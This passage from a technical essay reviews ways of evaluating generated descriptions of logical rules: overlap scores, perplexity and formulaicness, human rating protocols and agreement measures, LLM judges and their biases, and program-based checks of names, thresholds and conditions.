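P is the average similarity between each piece of the generated text and its closest match in the reference. R is the same average for each piece of the reference, matched against the generated text. "Refused" can now get credit for being close to "denied".

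But "above" is also close to "below", because the two words occur in much the same contexts. Even if they were not close, the average would still be high. If the eight unchanged words in the loan sentence have a similarity of 1 and "above" has only 0.5, P is 0.94.

### Seven scores for faithful texts

Calò and colleagues' study of LoLa, the grammar that simplifies a formula before wording it, is a useful test of these scores because the meaning hardly varied. Three systems translated formulas from a corpus of about 5,500: a nearly literal generator, Ranta's grammar and LoLa. Calò and colleagues took all the output to be faithful, apart from its ambiguities. The reference texts were the English sentences that the exercises asked students to put into logic. All scores are out of 100:

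| Score | What it compares | Literal | Ranta | LoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | n-grams | 9.7 | 11.7 | 17.3 |
| ROUGE-L | longest shared sequence | 31.5 | 36.5 | 45.0 |
| METEOR | words, stems and synonyms | 46.7 | 50.1 | 53.9 |
| BERTScore | word vectors | 88.1 | 89.0 | 90.8 |
| SBERT | one vector per sentence | 72.2 | 72.9 | 77.9 |
| Word Mover's Distance | word vectors | 1.2 | 14.7 | 38.9 |
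| Sentence Mover's Similarity | sentence vectors | 6.3 | 23.7 | 54.1 |

BLEU doesn't measure correctness, and all three systems score low on it because their wording differs from the reference texts. For example, "Nothing is a cube" has a ROUGE-L of 0 against the reference "There are no cubes", although the two sentences mean the same thing.

The researchers expected scores based on meaning to be about the same for all three systems, and only BERTScore came close. They took this as a sign that BERTScore handles meaning better than the other scores. That is possible, but the results may also be similar because BERTScore tends to use a narrow part of its scale. The individual texts in their plots all score between about 0.84 and 0.98. The comparison also contained no wrong translations, so it couldn't show whether BERTScore drops when the meaning is wrong, as a score that detects meaning must.

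Calò and colleagues also compared three of the scores with people's performance. To measure comprehension, they showed participants a translation and asked whether another sentence followed from it. To measure fluency, they asked participants to rank the three systems' translations of a formula. Rank 1 was the best, so a useful score should correlate negatively with rank.

| Score | Correlation with comprehension (57 texts) | Correlation with fluency rank (27 texts) |
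|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.05 | −0.48 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.08 | −0.51 |
| SBERT | 0.01 | −0.35 (not significant) |

With 57 texts, a measured correlation of 0.05 could reflect a true value from about −0.2 to 0.3. The participants' answers also agreed only weakly with one another, which makes any correlation harder to find. A modest link with comprehension is still possible, but a strong one is unlikely.

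A text can score high on overlap with the reference even when readers misunderstand it. In one example, the reference was "b is larger than both a and e". Ranta's grammar expressed this as a negated "if" sentence that began "It is not the case that if b is larger than a" and ended with a second negation about e. This version had a BERTScore of 0.90, but only a third of the participants' answers about it were correct.

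### What Zephyr's scores show

*Rule2Text* used overlap scores to measure the effect of fine-tuning Zephyr, the small open model, on descriptions that Gemini had mostly written.

| Score | Freebase, before | Freebase, after | Biomedical, before | Biomedical, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| ROUGE | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| METEOR | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.81 |

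*Rule2Text* attributes the biomedical ROUGE score of 0.02 to the untrained model's difficulty with content, and the rise to 0.78 to successful adaptation. But a ROUGE of 0.02 is hard to reconcile with a BLEU of 0.38 for the same texts. The study doesn't specify which n-gram lengths it used for BLEU or which ROUGE score it computed, so checking whether the two scores are compatible requires going back to the formulas.

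If BLEU was the usual version, a score of 0.38 means at least about 38% of Zephyr's words matched the references, because single words match at least as often as longer runs of words. BLEU also penalizes short texts, so ROUGE-1 recall would be at least about 0.38 too. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L would be lower, but still well above 0.02.

The baseline scores make more sense if BLEU counted only single words and ROUGE counted pairs. Zephyr and Gemini could both have used words like "drug" and "protein" while rarely putting the same two words in a row. But ROUGE is higher than BLEU after training, which under this explanation would require the trained model's texts to be at least 40% longer than the references. That seems odd for a model trained to imitate them. The scores could also come from a fault in the evaluation code.

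The 39-fold increase in ROUGE is therefore a poor measure of improvement. METEOR's rise from 0.36 to 0.81 is better evidence that Zephyr's wording moved much closer to the references. Matching the references is easier for the biomedical graph than for Freebase, because the biomedical graph has only 51 relations and five entity types, so 400 training examples can cover most of the standard phrases.

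Closer wording may mean better descriptions, but it may also mean that Zephyr learned to write like Gemini. The untrained model could have described a rule correctly in its own words and still scored badly. If Gemini made a mistake in a reference, a Zephyr text that repeated the mistake would score higher than one that corrected it. This is a particular concern for the biomedical rules, because the 100 rules that people had annotated directly were all from Freebase.

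Papineni and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They found that one reference per text can be enough to rank translation systems, as long as the references don't all come from the same translator. Gemini wrote most of the references here, so its wording habits count as correct throughout.

Zephyr's BLEU of 0.71 is also not comparable to LoLa's 0.17 (17.3 on a 100-point scale), because LoLa's references were sentences that people had written before any of the systems existed, while Zephyr had trained on hundreds of texts in the same style as its references. The number of references also affects the score. In Papineni and colleagues' tests, the same human translator scored 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two.

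### Perplexity and formulaicness

Some scores need no reference. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | earlier words))

If a language model gives every word in a text a probability of 1/20, the text's perplexity is 20. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable, and developers often treat it as a sign of fluency. The calculation uses neither the rule nor a reference text, so it can't detect a mismatch between the text and the rule.

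In *Rule2Text*, more accurate descriptions sometimes had worse (higher) perplexity. Adding variable types to GPT-3.5 Turbo's prompt made its descriptions more correct but raised their perplexity from 29 to 33. Without types, descriptions of two-atom rules were more correct than those of three-atom rules but had a higher perplexity (34 versus 26).

Perplexity can even be misleading about fluency. In *Incorporating Formulaicness in the Automatic Evaluation of Naturalness* (2025), Calò, Chen and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers to rate the naturalness of 86 sentences from 1 to 7. The more predictable a sentence was, the less natural people tended to find it (a correlation of −0.58). Stilted translations of formulas repeat phrases, which makes them easy to predict. The most predictable sentence in the set repeated "it is not the case that x is" twice and scored 3.5, while the least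 predictable, "No cube is large", scored 6.2.

A related score, SLOR, also accounts for the sentence's length and the rarity of its words. Its correlation with naturalness was 0.53 in the right direction.

The same study introduced formulaicness, a measure of how closely a text mirrors the structure of its formula. Calò's doctoral thesis, *Automatically Expressing the Meaning of Logical Formulae in Natural Language* (2026), presents the measure as an addition to existing scores. A formulaic text might begin "For all x, if x is a cube, then …". Such a text is often undesirable, but it may suit a student learning what the connectives mean or an auditor comparing a description with its rule piece by piece.

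To build the measure, the researchers collected 570 sentences from the nearly literal generator, Ranta's grammar, LoLa and people. They gave each sentence a formulaicness score between 0 and 1, drawn at random from a range that depended on its source. The nearly literal generator had the highest range and people the lowest. The ranges for the three systems came from the fluency rankings in the LoLa study. They then trained a small language model to predict these scores from the sentences.

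To judge naturalness, they combined the prediction F with an existing score M:

combined = (αM + β(1 − F)) / (α + β)

The weights α and β determine how much each part counts. The table shows the correlation with people's ratings, with every score arranged so that higher should mean more natural:

| Existing score | Alone | Combined with formulaicness |
|---|---|---|
| GRUEN, which rates grammar and other qualities | −0.16 | 0.55 |
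| Flesch Reading Ease, based on sentence and word length | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Perplexity | −0.58 | 0.40 |
| SLOR | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as a judge | 0.39 | 0.59 |

Formulaicness alone had a correlation of −0.59 with naturalness, about as strong as those of the best combinations, with less formulaic texts rated more natural. Adding it to the other metrics improved every correlation, as the thesis emphasises, but only the combination with SLOR did better than formulaicness alone. Even that small advantage may be overstated, since the researchers appear to have fitted the weights to ratings of the same 86 sentences.

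Despite its name, the formulaicness score doesn't compare a sentence with its formula. The trained model receives only the sentence, and its training scores come from a ranking of fluency, not a comparison of structures. It has learned to recognise signs of literal translation, such as "it is not the case that" and single-letter variables. A sentence with the wrong connective could therefore get the same score as the correct one. The raters were told to ignore meaning and judge only the structure of each sentence, so their ratings can't show whether a description is correct either.

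### When these scores are useful

Overlap scores work best for monitoring the effects of daily changes to a system, the purpose Papineni and colleagues had in mind. A developer can keep a fixed set of rules with descriptions that people have checked, and score the generator against them after each change to the prompt or model. If a new setting cuts off long descriptions, recall will fall. Scores will also drop sharply if the generator starts to print raw relation labels or answer in another language.

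Overlap scores are much more reliable when averaged over many texts than for single texts. When Banerjee and Lavie compared seven systems for translating Chinese, METEOR's overall scores correlated at 0.96 with human ratings of the systems, against 0.82 for BLEU. For individual sentences, METEOR's average correlation was only 0.33.

The developer also needs to know whether a drop in score is larger than chance would produce. Papineni and colleagues split 500 sentences into 20 blocks of 25 and computed BLEU for each block. Two of their systems averaged 0.081 and 0.090, and this small difference was consistent enough across the blocks to be statistically significant. The same method can compare two versions of one generator, as long as both are scored on the same rules and references.

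A stable average score can hide serious errors. Deleting "not" from a 20-word description leaves ROUGE-1 recall at 0.95, and a new prompt might cause this error in one description in fifty while improving the wording of the others. It is therefore reasonable to read the low-scoring descriptions first, but not to skip the rest because they score high. If the generator uses templates, the developer doesn't need a score, because a program can list every sentence that changed.

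## Scoring by human raters and by model judges

A person or a language model can score a description by comparing it directly with the rule, without a reference text. Either can miss errors, so anyone who relies on the scores needs to know how often that happens.

### A rating protocol

*Rule2Text* has a fairly complete protocol for human rating. Besides choosing three annotators who knew logical notation, the researchers trained them on the labels in the graphs and on the rating criteria. The annotators saw the types of the variables as well as the rule and an instantiation, but they did not know which model had written the text. Each annotator worked alone and gave these ratings:

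| Rating | Scale | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 to 5 | Whether the description includes every component of the rule in its exact logical flow |
| Clarity | 1 to 5 | How easy and natural the description is to read |
| Missed entities and missed relations | Two counts | Content of the rule that the description leaves out |
| Hallucinated entities and hallucinated relations | Two counts | Content of the description that is not in the rule |
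| Logicalness | 1 to 3 | Whether the rule itself makes sense |

The last rating is useful because mined rules are often odd. Without it, an annotator might mark down a faithful description of a silly rule, or accept a wrong description because it makes more sense than the rule. The annotators seem to have judged the rules and their descriptions separately. They rated rules with three atoms slightly more logical than rules with two (2.62 against 2.50), but rated the descriptions of the three-atom rules less correct.

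Clarity is harder to rate separately from the other criteria because every rater had the rule and an example at hand, and a confusing sentence is easier to follow for someone who already knows what it should mean. Ratings from people who haven't seen the rule would better reflect how clear the text is to its intended readers.

The four counts measure missing and invented content, but not whether the description connects the parts of the rule correctly. Suppose the rule is "anyone who works in a city lives there" and the description is "anyone who lives in a city works there". Both relations are present and nothing has been added, so all four counts are zero. They would also be zero if the description had left out a "not" or grouped the loan rule's conditions wrongly. A protocol for more complicated rules should have raters check direction, negation, grouping, thresholds and the strength of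 the rule separately.

An average correctness score can hide serious errors. A hundred descriptions average 4.68 if 68 score 5 and 32 score 4, but also if 92 score 5 and 8 score 1, which means completely wrong. For someone who has to rely on the descriptions, the share with any error in their logic is more useful.

Instantiations can also mislead annotators. Someone who sees only a tennis example may mistake a rule about athletes for one about tennis players, as Gemini did.

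After scoring, the annotators discussed a random sample of their decisions, which exposed some mistakes and led to corrections. Discussion improves the final scores but makes the raters less independent, so a study should calculate agreement from the scores they gave before the discussion.

### Measuring agreement

Simple percentages exaggerate agreement when most scores are the same. If two raters each randomly give a 5 to 90% of descriptions and a 4 to the rest, they will still agree on 82% of them.

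Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between scores for the same description. Dₑ is the average disagreement between scores paired regardless of description. On a numerical scale, the disagreement between two scores is the square of their difference. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Spearman correlation compares only the order in which two raters rank the descriptions. If there are no ties, the formula is:

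ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of descriptions and d is the difference between a description's two ranks. The correlation ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Suppose one rater gives four descriptions 5, 4, 3 and 2, and a stricter rater gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1. Both raters rank the descriptions in the same order, so the Spearman correlation is 1. But Dₒ is 1 and Dₑ is 3.43, so alpha is 0.71.

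In *Agreement is overrated*, Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019) argue for using correlation to assess the reliability of human ratings. Correlation is reasonable for finding out which of two prompts works better, since a strict rater and a lenient one can both prefer the same prompt. It is not enough if the developer plans to publish every description that scores at least 4.5, because the two raters would approve different descriptions.

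Alpha can be low even when raters rarely disagree. If two raters both accept 94 of 100 descriptions, both reject 2 and disagree about the other 4, they agree 96% of the time, but alpha is 0.48. This is because they reject so few descriptions that chance alone would produce high agreement.

*Rule2Text* reports no alpha or correlation between its three annotators. This makes its results for model judges harder to interpret, because a judge is unlikely to agree with the annotators much more than they agree with one another.

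Raters may find it especially hard to agree on correctness. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues asked 9 AI experts and 11 laypeople to rate answers to questions about loan and diabetes predictions. Some answers came from templates and others from a GPT model. The researchers told raters to treat any information missing from the supplied material as incorrect, even if it was plausible. Agreement on coherence, measured by alpha, was 0.47 among experts and 0.49 among laypeople. For factual correctness it was 0.02 and 0.04, even though the researchers used only the three most consistent raters in each group.

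The experts' agreement was probably low partly because most answers had few errors. Their agreement on correctness was highest, at 0.30, for explanations of how much each factor had contributed to a prediction. The model made the most mistakes on these, and the experts rated its versions only 2.35 out of 5 on average.

Expertise also affected the scores. Experts rated the templates as more factually correct than the model's answers (4.54 against 3.82), while laypeople gave the model slightly higher scores (3.79 against 3.59, not statistically significant). If a study of rule descriptions recruits raters without experience of logic, its scores may therefore measure how convincing the texts are.

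### Flaws in earlier evaluations

Calò's 2026 thesis includes a survey of how researchers have used people to evaluate hallucinations. It found that studies often omit the annotation guidelines, the design of the interface, the level of agreement, and who the annotators were and what they earned. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, counted such gaps in 64 evaluations published between 2019 and 2024:

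| What the evaluation reported | Number out of 64 |
|---|---|
| Annotation guidelines | 46 |
| A measure of agreement between annotators | 37 |
| Steps to ensure quality, such as training or a pilot study | 22 |
| All ten kinds of information in the survey | 8 |

Only two evaluations reported low agreement. Schmidtová and colleagues suggest that researchers may have left out poor results, so published figures could make hallucinations look easier to recognise than they are. Only one paper used a standard form such as the one in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet* (Shimorina and Belz, 2022).

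Calò also had people and language models classify errors using a logic-based framework. People's accuracy was only low to modest, depending on the subject, while the models were promising enough that larger-scale annotation seemed possible. Van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, had already proposed using logic to combine existing classifications of hallucination and omission.

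Such a classification can be difficult when the text describes a rule. In logical terms, a description omits something if it follows from the rule but the rule doesn't follow from it, and adds something if the reverse holds. Without its income condition, the loan rule becomes: "Refuse anyone with at least two late payments or an account under a year old." Logically, this sentence adds to the rule, because it refuses everyone the rule refuses and others too. Yet the obvious label is omission, because a condition is missing.

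The reverse happens when a rule covers athletes but its description mentions only tennis players. The description adds the word "tennis", but its claim covers fewer people and so is weaker. An annotator who looks for missing and extra words will get both examples the wrong way round.

### A judge that compares

*Rule2Text* uses a language model as a judge to grade far more descriptions than three human annotators could. The judge gets the same information as the annotators but grades only correctness, since clarity is more subjective.

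The researchers prompted the model to assess the description, not to write a new one. A judge that writes its own version may treat it as the right answer and mark down any text that differs, even if its own version is wrong. To keep the judge comparing the description with the rule, they had it work through a series of checks, such as "Do all variable entities stated in the rule appear in the explanation?" If the answer was no, the judge had to list the missing ones. The prompt also defined each score and gave three scored descriptions as examples. The researchers ran the judge three times on each description to see how much its scores varied.

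Yes-or-no questions also let a person check the answers. But a question about whether entities are present has the same weakness as the annotators' counts, because the answer is still yes when the description reverses the rule. For the loan rule, the prompt would need questions about logic, such as "Which statement is the conclusion?" and "Does the description allow a refusal when there are no late payments?"

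Running a model judge repeatedly measures only its consistency. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. If a judge misreads a relation label the same way in three runs, averaging the scores won't correct the error.

### Why the correlation rose

The first *Rule2Text* study tested two judges, each on descriptions from two generators:

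| Judge | Generator | Spearman correlation with annotators |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o mini | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.43 |

The later study reports a Spearman correlation of 0.69 between Gemini's scores and the annotators' on 100 descriptions, and an alpha of 0.59. The judge and the annotators tended to agree about which descriptions were better, but less about the exact scores. By a common convention, an alpha below 0.667 is too low even for tentative conclusions. The increase from 0.43 or 0.50 to 0.69 could mean the judge had improved, but the test had also changed.

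In the first study, the judge gave whole-number scores, and the researchers rounded the annotators' averages to match. Rounding removed many of the differences that a ranking depends on. For example, averages of 4.67 and 5 both became 5. The later study kept the decimals and averaged the judge's three runs, which partly cancelled out random variation between runs.

Averaging the runs probably had a limited effect. If two runs of a judge correlate at r, averaging three runs multiplies the correlation with the annotators by roughly √(3/(1 + 2r)). With r at 0.7, a correlation of 0.43 would rise to only 0.48. It would reach 0.69 only if r were about 0.08, which would mean that the judge's scores were almost random from one run to the next. This calculation doesn't account for rounding.

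The later paper's prompt may also have been better. That paper describes the questions, definitions and examples in detail, while the earlier one says little about its prompt. No comparison of the two prompts on the same descriptions is available. The later paper also mentions that human ratings can be used to refine the prompt. If the researchers refined it with the same 100 descriptions they used for the test, the result would overstate how well the judge does on new ones.

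A wider range of quality could explain much of the increase by itself, because descriptions are easier to rank when they differ more in quality. The first study calculated each correlation from a single generator's descriptions, most of which were good. The later set came from two phases of the project and included weaker descriptions from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Suppose a judge's score is always the annotators' score plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the annotators' scores have a standard deviation of s, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two is:

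s / √(s² + 1)

The correlation is 0.45 when s is 0.5 and 0.71 when s is 1, even though the judge is equally inaccurate in both cases.

### Self-preference

A model may score its own descriptions too highly. This is a particular concern for *Rule2Text* because Gemini both wrote and graded most of the texts used to train Zephyr. The researchers chose Gemini as the judge because they concluded from the first study that it did not favour its own output, while GPT-4o mini did.

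The correlations in the first study can't show whether judges favor their own descriptions. If a judge added half a point to the score of every description it had written, the order of those descriptions would stay the same, and so would the correlation. GPT-4o mini's correlation was much lower for Gemini's descriptions than for its own, but Gemini's correlation was also lower for those descriptions, perhaps because most of them were good and therefore hard to rank.

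A better test for self-preference compares the model's scores with human ones, because a model's own texts may deserve higher scores. The annotators gave Gemini's descriptions an average of 4.67 and GPT-4o mini's an average of 4.45. Suppose, for illustration, that Gemini as a judge gave them 4.80 and 4.40. Its scores would be 0.13 above the human average for its own descriptions and 0.05 below it for GPT-4o mini's, which would suggest a self-preference of 0.18 points.

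*Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews evidence that model judges favour texts from related models as well as their own. One study it covers, by Pombal and colleagues, found this preference even when judges scored texts against a rubric, so detailed criteria like those in *Rule2Text* may not prevent it. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* summarises other work that links the preference to how familiar a text is to the judge, so using a judge from a different model family may not remove it completely.

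Even without any preference, a judge that misinterprets the same things as the generator, such as a concatenated Freebase label, is likely to miss the resulting errors.

### Noticing a change in meaning

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges respond to small edits that alter a sentence's meaning. The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Some edits changed only the claim's wording, order or format. Others made the claim stronger or broader, for example by removing a condition or a word such as "may". Three people checked the edits without knowing which version was the original, and the researchers kept only the edits that a majority agreed had the intended effect.

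The seven judges, all fairly small or inexpensive models, kept the same verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits. They changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the meaning:

| Edit | Share of cases in which the verdict changed |
|---|---|
| Strengthening a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | 44.5% |
| Removing a condition | 37.9% |
| Widening the population | 29.9% |
| Removing a hedge, such as "may" | 21.0% |

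Even the most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to only 56% of the changes in meaning. All of these edits resemble errors in rule descriptions, such as dropping the income condition from the loan rule or turning "usually" into a flat statement. The comparison is not exact, because deciding whether evidence supports a claim is less clear-cut than comparing a sentence with a formula. Stronger judges may also do better.

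A developer can easily run the same kind of test on rules. A person or program takes descriptions that people have confirmed as correct, then makes one harmless change to some and one logical change, such as swapping "and" for "or", to others. The developer counts how often each kind of change affects the judge's score. Rules suit this test well because the developer can check an edited description against the formula to see whether it is still correct.

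The wording of the judge's instructions can also matter. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges the same items under differently worded instructions that asked for the same decision. They also repeated each instruction unchanged so they could subtract the judge's ordinary variation. On average, rewording reduced agreement by 18 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, and by 6 points when they answered yes or no to whether a statement was accurate. This gives some support to asking yes-or-no questions about a description, although the two tasks differ in more than their scales.

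One judge, a Claude Haiku model, gave the same coherence rating 99.8% of the time when the instruction was repeated exactly, but only 79% of the time when it was reworded. Repeating the same instruction three times, as *Rule2Text* does, would not reveal this sensitivity to wording.

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) obtained more favourable results with ten newer reasoning models. When the judges rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences on a scale of 1 to 7, their averages differed from human averages by only 0.11 points. They were also 96.5% accurate at deciding whether an answer matched a known correct answer. That figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers counted the judges' own verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the setups agreed.

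Judges varied much more in the kind of mistakes they made than in the number. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer. Detailed prompts lowered leniency by 29 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56 points, usually with little effect on accuracy. Two judges with the same accuracy may therefore accept very different numbers of wrong descriptions.

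### Screening a thousand descriptions

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 descriptions, of which 100 are wrong. A judge flags some for a person to review and passes the rest:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong descriptions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Correct descriptions | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| Total | 215 | 785 | 1,000 |

Of the 1,000 descriptions, 10% are wrong. The judge flags 80% of the wrong ones and 15% of the correct ones. A person then has to review the 215 flagged descriptions instead of all 1,000, and 63% of those are correct. Of the 785 that pass, 20 are wrong, or about 2.5%.

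The judge makes the right decision in 845 cases, so its accuracy is 84.5%. A judge that passed everything would be 90% accurate but would catch none of the wrong descriptions. A more lenient judge with the same accuracy as the first might miss 60 wrong descriptions and flag only 95 correct ones. It would pass 865 descriptions, and 6.9% of them would be wrong.

The results also depend on how often the generator is wrong. If 300 of the 1,000 descriptions were wrong and the judge had the same rates, it would pass 655, including 60 wrong ones (9.2%). If only 10 were wrong, it would pass about 843, including 2 wrong ones, but about 95% of the descriptions it flagged would be correct. A developer can't apply the 2.5% figure to another set of rules without knowing how many of the new descriptions are wrong.

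Judges tend to miss the same errors, so adding a second judge helps less than it would if their mistakes were unrelated. If they were unrelated, a second judge that also caught 80% of errors would let through only 4 of the 20 that remained, though it would also flag about 115 more correct descriptions. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a study by Kohli of nine leading judges from seven model families, whose errors overlapped so much that together they provided about as much information as two independent judges.

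People should also check a random sample of the descriptions that passed, because reviewing only the flagged ones can't reveal what the judge missed. The sample has to be fairly large. If 20 of 785 descriptions were wrong, a random sample of 100 would miss all 20 about 6% of the time.

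## Checking names, numbers and conditions by program

A program can check part of a description directly against the rule, without a reference text. It lists the rule's elements, extracts the claims in the description, and compares the two lists. This automates the counts of missed and invented elements that the *Rule2Text* annotators made by hand, and it can also cover thresholds and comparison signs.

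### The loan rule, item by item

Suppose a generator describes the loan rule as "The lender refuses applicants who earn under 30,000, have more than two late payments and rent their home." The comparison looks like this:

| Item | Rule | Description | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | below 30,000 | under 30,000 | match |
| Late payments | at least 2 | more than 2 | wrong comparison sign |
| Account age | under 1 year | nothing | missing |
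| Home | nothing | rents | invented |
| Conclusion | deny | refuse | match |

The program has to recognise different wordings of the same condition. "Twelve months" means the same as "a year", and "more than one late payment" means the same as "at least two" because late payments come in whole numbers. The program also has to check that each feature appears with its own comparison sign and threshold. If the rule were "an income under 30,000 and at least 2 late payments", a program that only checked for the right names and numbers would accept "an income under 2 and at least 30,000 late payments".

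Researchers who generate text from data have long used a score of this kind. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) gives the formula for the slot error rate, where a slot is one item that the text should express:

SER = (missed + added + wrong values + repetitions) / slots

The description above misses one item, adds one and gets one value wrong, out of four slots, so its error rate is 75%. The formula needs to change for rules because it counts repetition as an error. A faithful description that states the income condition twice to make the grouping clear would have an error rate of 25%.

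Exceptions cause a worse problem, because they can make a simple program reject a correct description and accept a wrong one. The correct sentence from the first section refuses low earners "unless they have fewer than two late payments and have held the account for at least a year". Both comparison signs after "unless" are the opposite of the rule's, so the program would report two errors. It would report none for the inverted version, "unless they have at least two late payments or an account under a year old", because every item matches the rule. To avoid this, the extractor must detect when a condition follows "unless" or "not" and reverse its sign before the comparison.

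### Errors in the extraction

The comparison is simple code, but extracting the items from free text is harder. Older extractors search for keywords or fixed patterns, which works well when the wording varies little. *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation* (2019) reports a manual check in which such a program handled 99.5% of generated texts correctly. In *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (2020), a pattern-based script was also 99.5% accurate on a generator's output, but only 82% on human-written texts, which were more varied.

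Language models handle varied wording better. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) tested GPT-4o on written explanations of predictions. The explanations came from SHAP, a method that gives each feature a signed number for how far it raised or lowered a prediction. GPT-4o extracted every feature's value, direction and importance rank from each text. Ordinary code then compared these with the original SHAP table.

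To create faulty texts, the researchers shuffled the SHAP numbers before generating 60 explanations. The check flagged all 60. It also flagged 8 of 60 explanations that the researchers had written themselves, but 7 of those 8 contained real mistakes or wording that left a rank or direction unclear. There was therefore one false alarm among 53 correct texts. The shuffled texts were a relatively easy test, because shuffling usually puts several errors into a text and the check needed to find only one. A text with a single wrong comparison sign would be a harder test.

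Generators also tended to "correct" input that looked implausible. When the researchers reversed the signs in the table, so that scoring goals appeared to lower a football team's chance of an award, four models restored the original direction for 15% to 31% of the features, compared with the roughly 4% the researchers would have expected. Mined rules are often odd, so the check may be most useful for rules that look wrong. An extractor could make the same correction when reading text, so its developer should test it on implausible rules too.

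### Three systems from 2026

Three recent studies show how such checks work in practice. They explain scores and recommendations from lists of factors and evidence, so only some of their checks apply to text about logical rules.

Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, checked explanations of credit card recommendations. An optimisation program chooses one to three cards for a person's spending and outputs its evidence, such as which card earns most on dining. A language model then explains the choice as a list of claims. For each claim, it must also declare the claim's type and the evidence, names and numbers it used. The checker applies four tests, called gates:

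1. The cited evidence must exist.
2. Every declared name must be on a list of allowed names.
3. Every declared number must exactly match an allowed number.
4. The evidence must be of the kind that the claim requires. A comparison of two cards, for example, must cite the record of which card won that category.

If any claims fail, the model receives the error messages and gets one chance to write a new list. The checker keeps whichever list has fewer failures, then deletes the claims that still fail. The table shows the results for 150 explanations per model:

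| Model | Claims that passed, before and after repair | Passing claims per explanation, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 19.7%, 28.0% | 1.60, 1.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.1%, 41.3% (not significant) | 4.29, 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1%, 54.3% | 7.15, 6.67 |

Llama and Sonnet had fewer passing claims after repair than before, perhaps partly because keeping the list with fewer failures favours shorter lists. After repair, at least 97% of each model's failing claims failed the fourth gate, mostly by citing real evidence of the wrong kind, so the low pass rates don't mean that most of the claims were false.

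The gates inspect only what the model declares. One claim passed even though it mentioned "general purchases", which was not an allowed name, because the model had declared no names. The checker also rejected some correct claims because it compared numbers as text and treated 2400.0 and 2400.00 as different. A checker for rules should extract the conditions from the description itself and compare thresholds as numbers.

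If a condition fails the check, the checker should block the whole description, because deleting only that condition can turn one rule into another. Without the income condition, for example, the text would describe a rule that refuses everyone with late payments or a new account. Deleting only what fails is reasonable for a list of separate facts.

As a secondary measure, Gupta had GPT-4o judge which of two explanations was more useful. In each of 150 pairs, one explanation contained only claims that had passed the checks, and the other was an unchecked explanation from a prompt without the detailed evidence. GPT-4o judged each pair in both orders. It chose the first text in 83% of the 300 calls, and swapping the order changed its choice for 66% of the pairs. It never declared a tie, so these figures imply that in nearly all the pairs where its choice changed, it picked whichever text came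 first. When it chose the same text in both orders, it mostly preferred the unchecked one. It had no access to the evidence, so this preference does not measure accuracy.

The second study is the credit-scoring audit by Pratama and Tseng, in which the generated text reversed the direction of three factors. Their pipeline followed common advice by limiting the list to the top-ranked factors and always choosing the most probable next word. They then checked that the finished text named only factors that had been supplied (membership), gave each the right sign (direction), and included the most important one (coverage).

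The text failed all three. It cited the applicant's age as a cause, although age was not one of the four factors supplied. The model probably took it from the applicant's full profile, which was also in the prompt. A rule generator that receives example cases along with the rule could copy details from them in the same way.

Pratama and Tseng recommend running these checks on every text and using a fixed template if a check fails. They describe the checks as automatic and free of model calls. This is true of the comparison, but a program still has to work out that "due to their age, income, and home ownership status" means all three factors raised the risk.

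In the third study, Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, trained a small model to estimate how much an advanced mathematics course would raise a student's chance of going to college. The model also explains each estimate as an average plus contributions from the student's characteristics. Their audit has four layers:

1. The contributions must add up to the estimate, and every number in the text must come from this calculation.
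2. The characteristics the text cites must be ones that really influence the estimate.
3. The recommendation must match the one from the original statistical model or, in simulations, the known right answer.
4. The audit looks separately for the most harmful error, which is recommending the course to someone it would hurt.

A larger language model wrote the training texts, and each text entered the training set only after passing the audit, with repairs if necessary. Of 1,834 texts written by the small model, 98.8% passed the check of their numbers and wording without repairs. Pan and colleagues call the remaining errors minor slips, such as a direction word that contradicts the sign of a small contribution. In a rule, the same kind of slip could turn "below 30,000" into "above 30,000".

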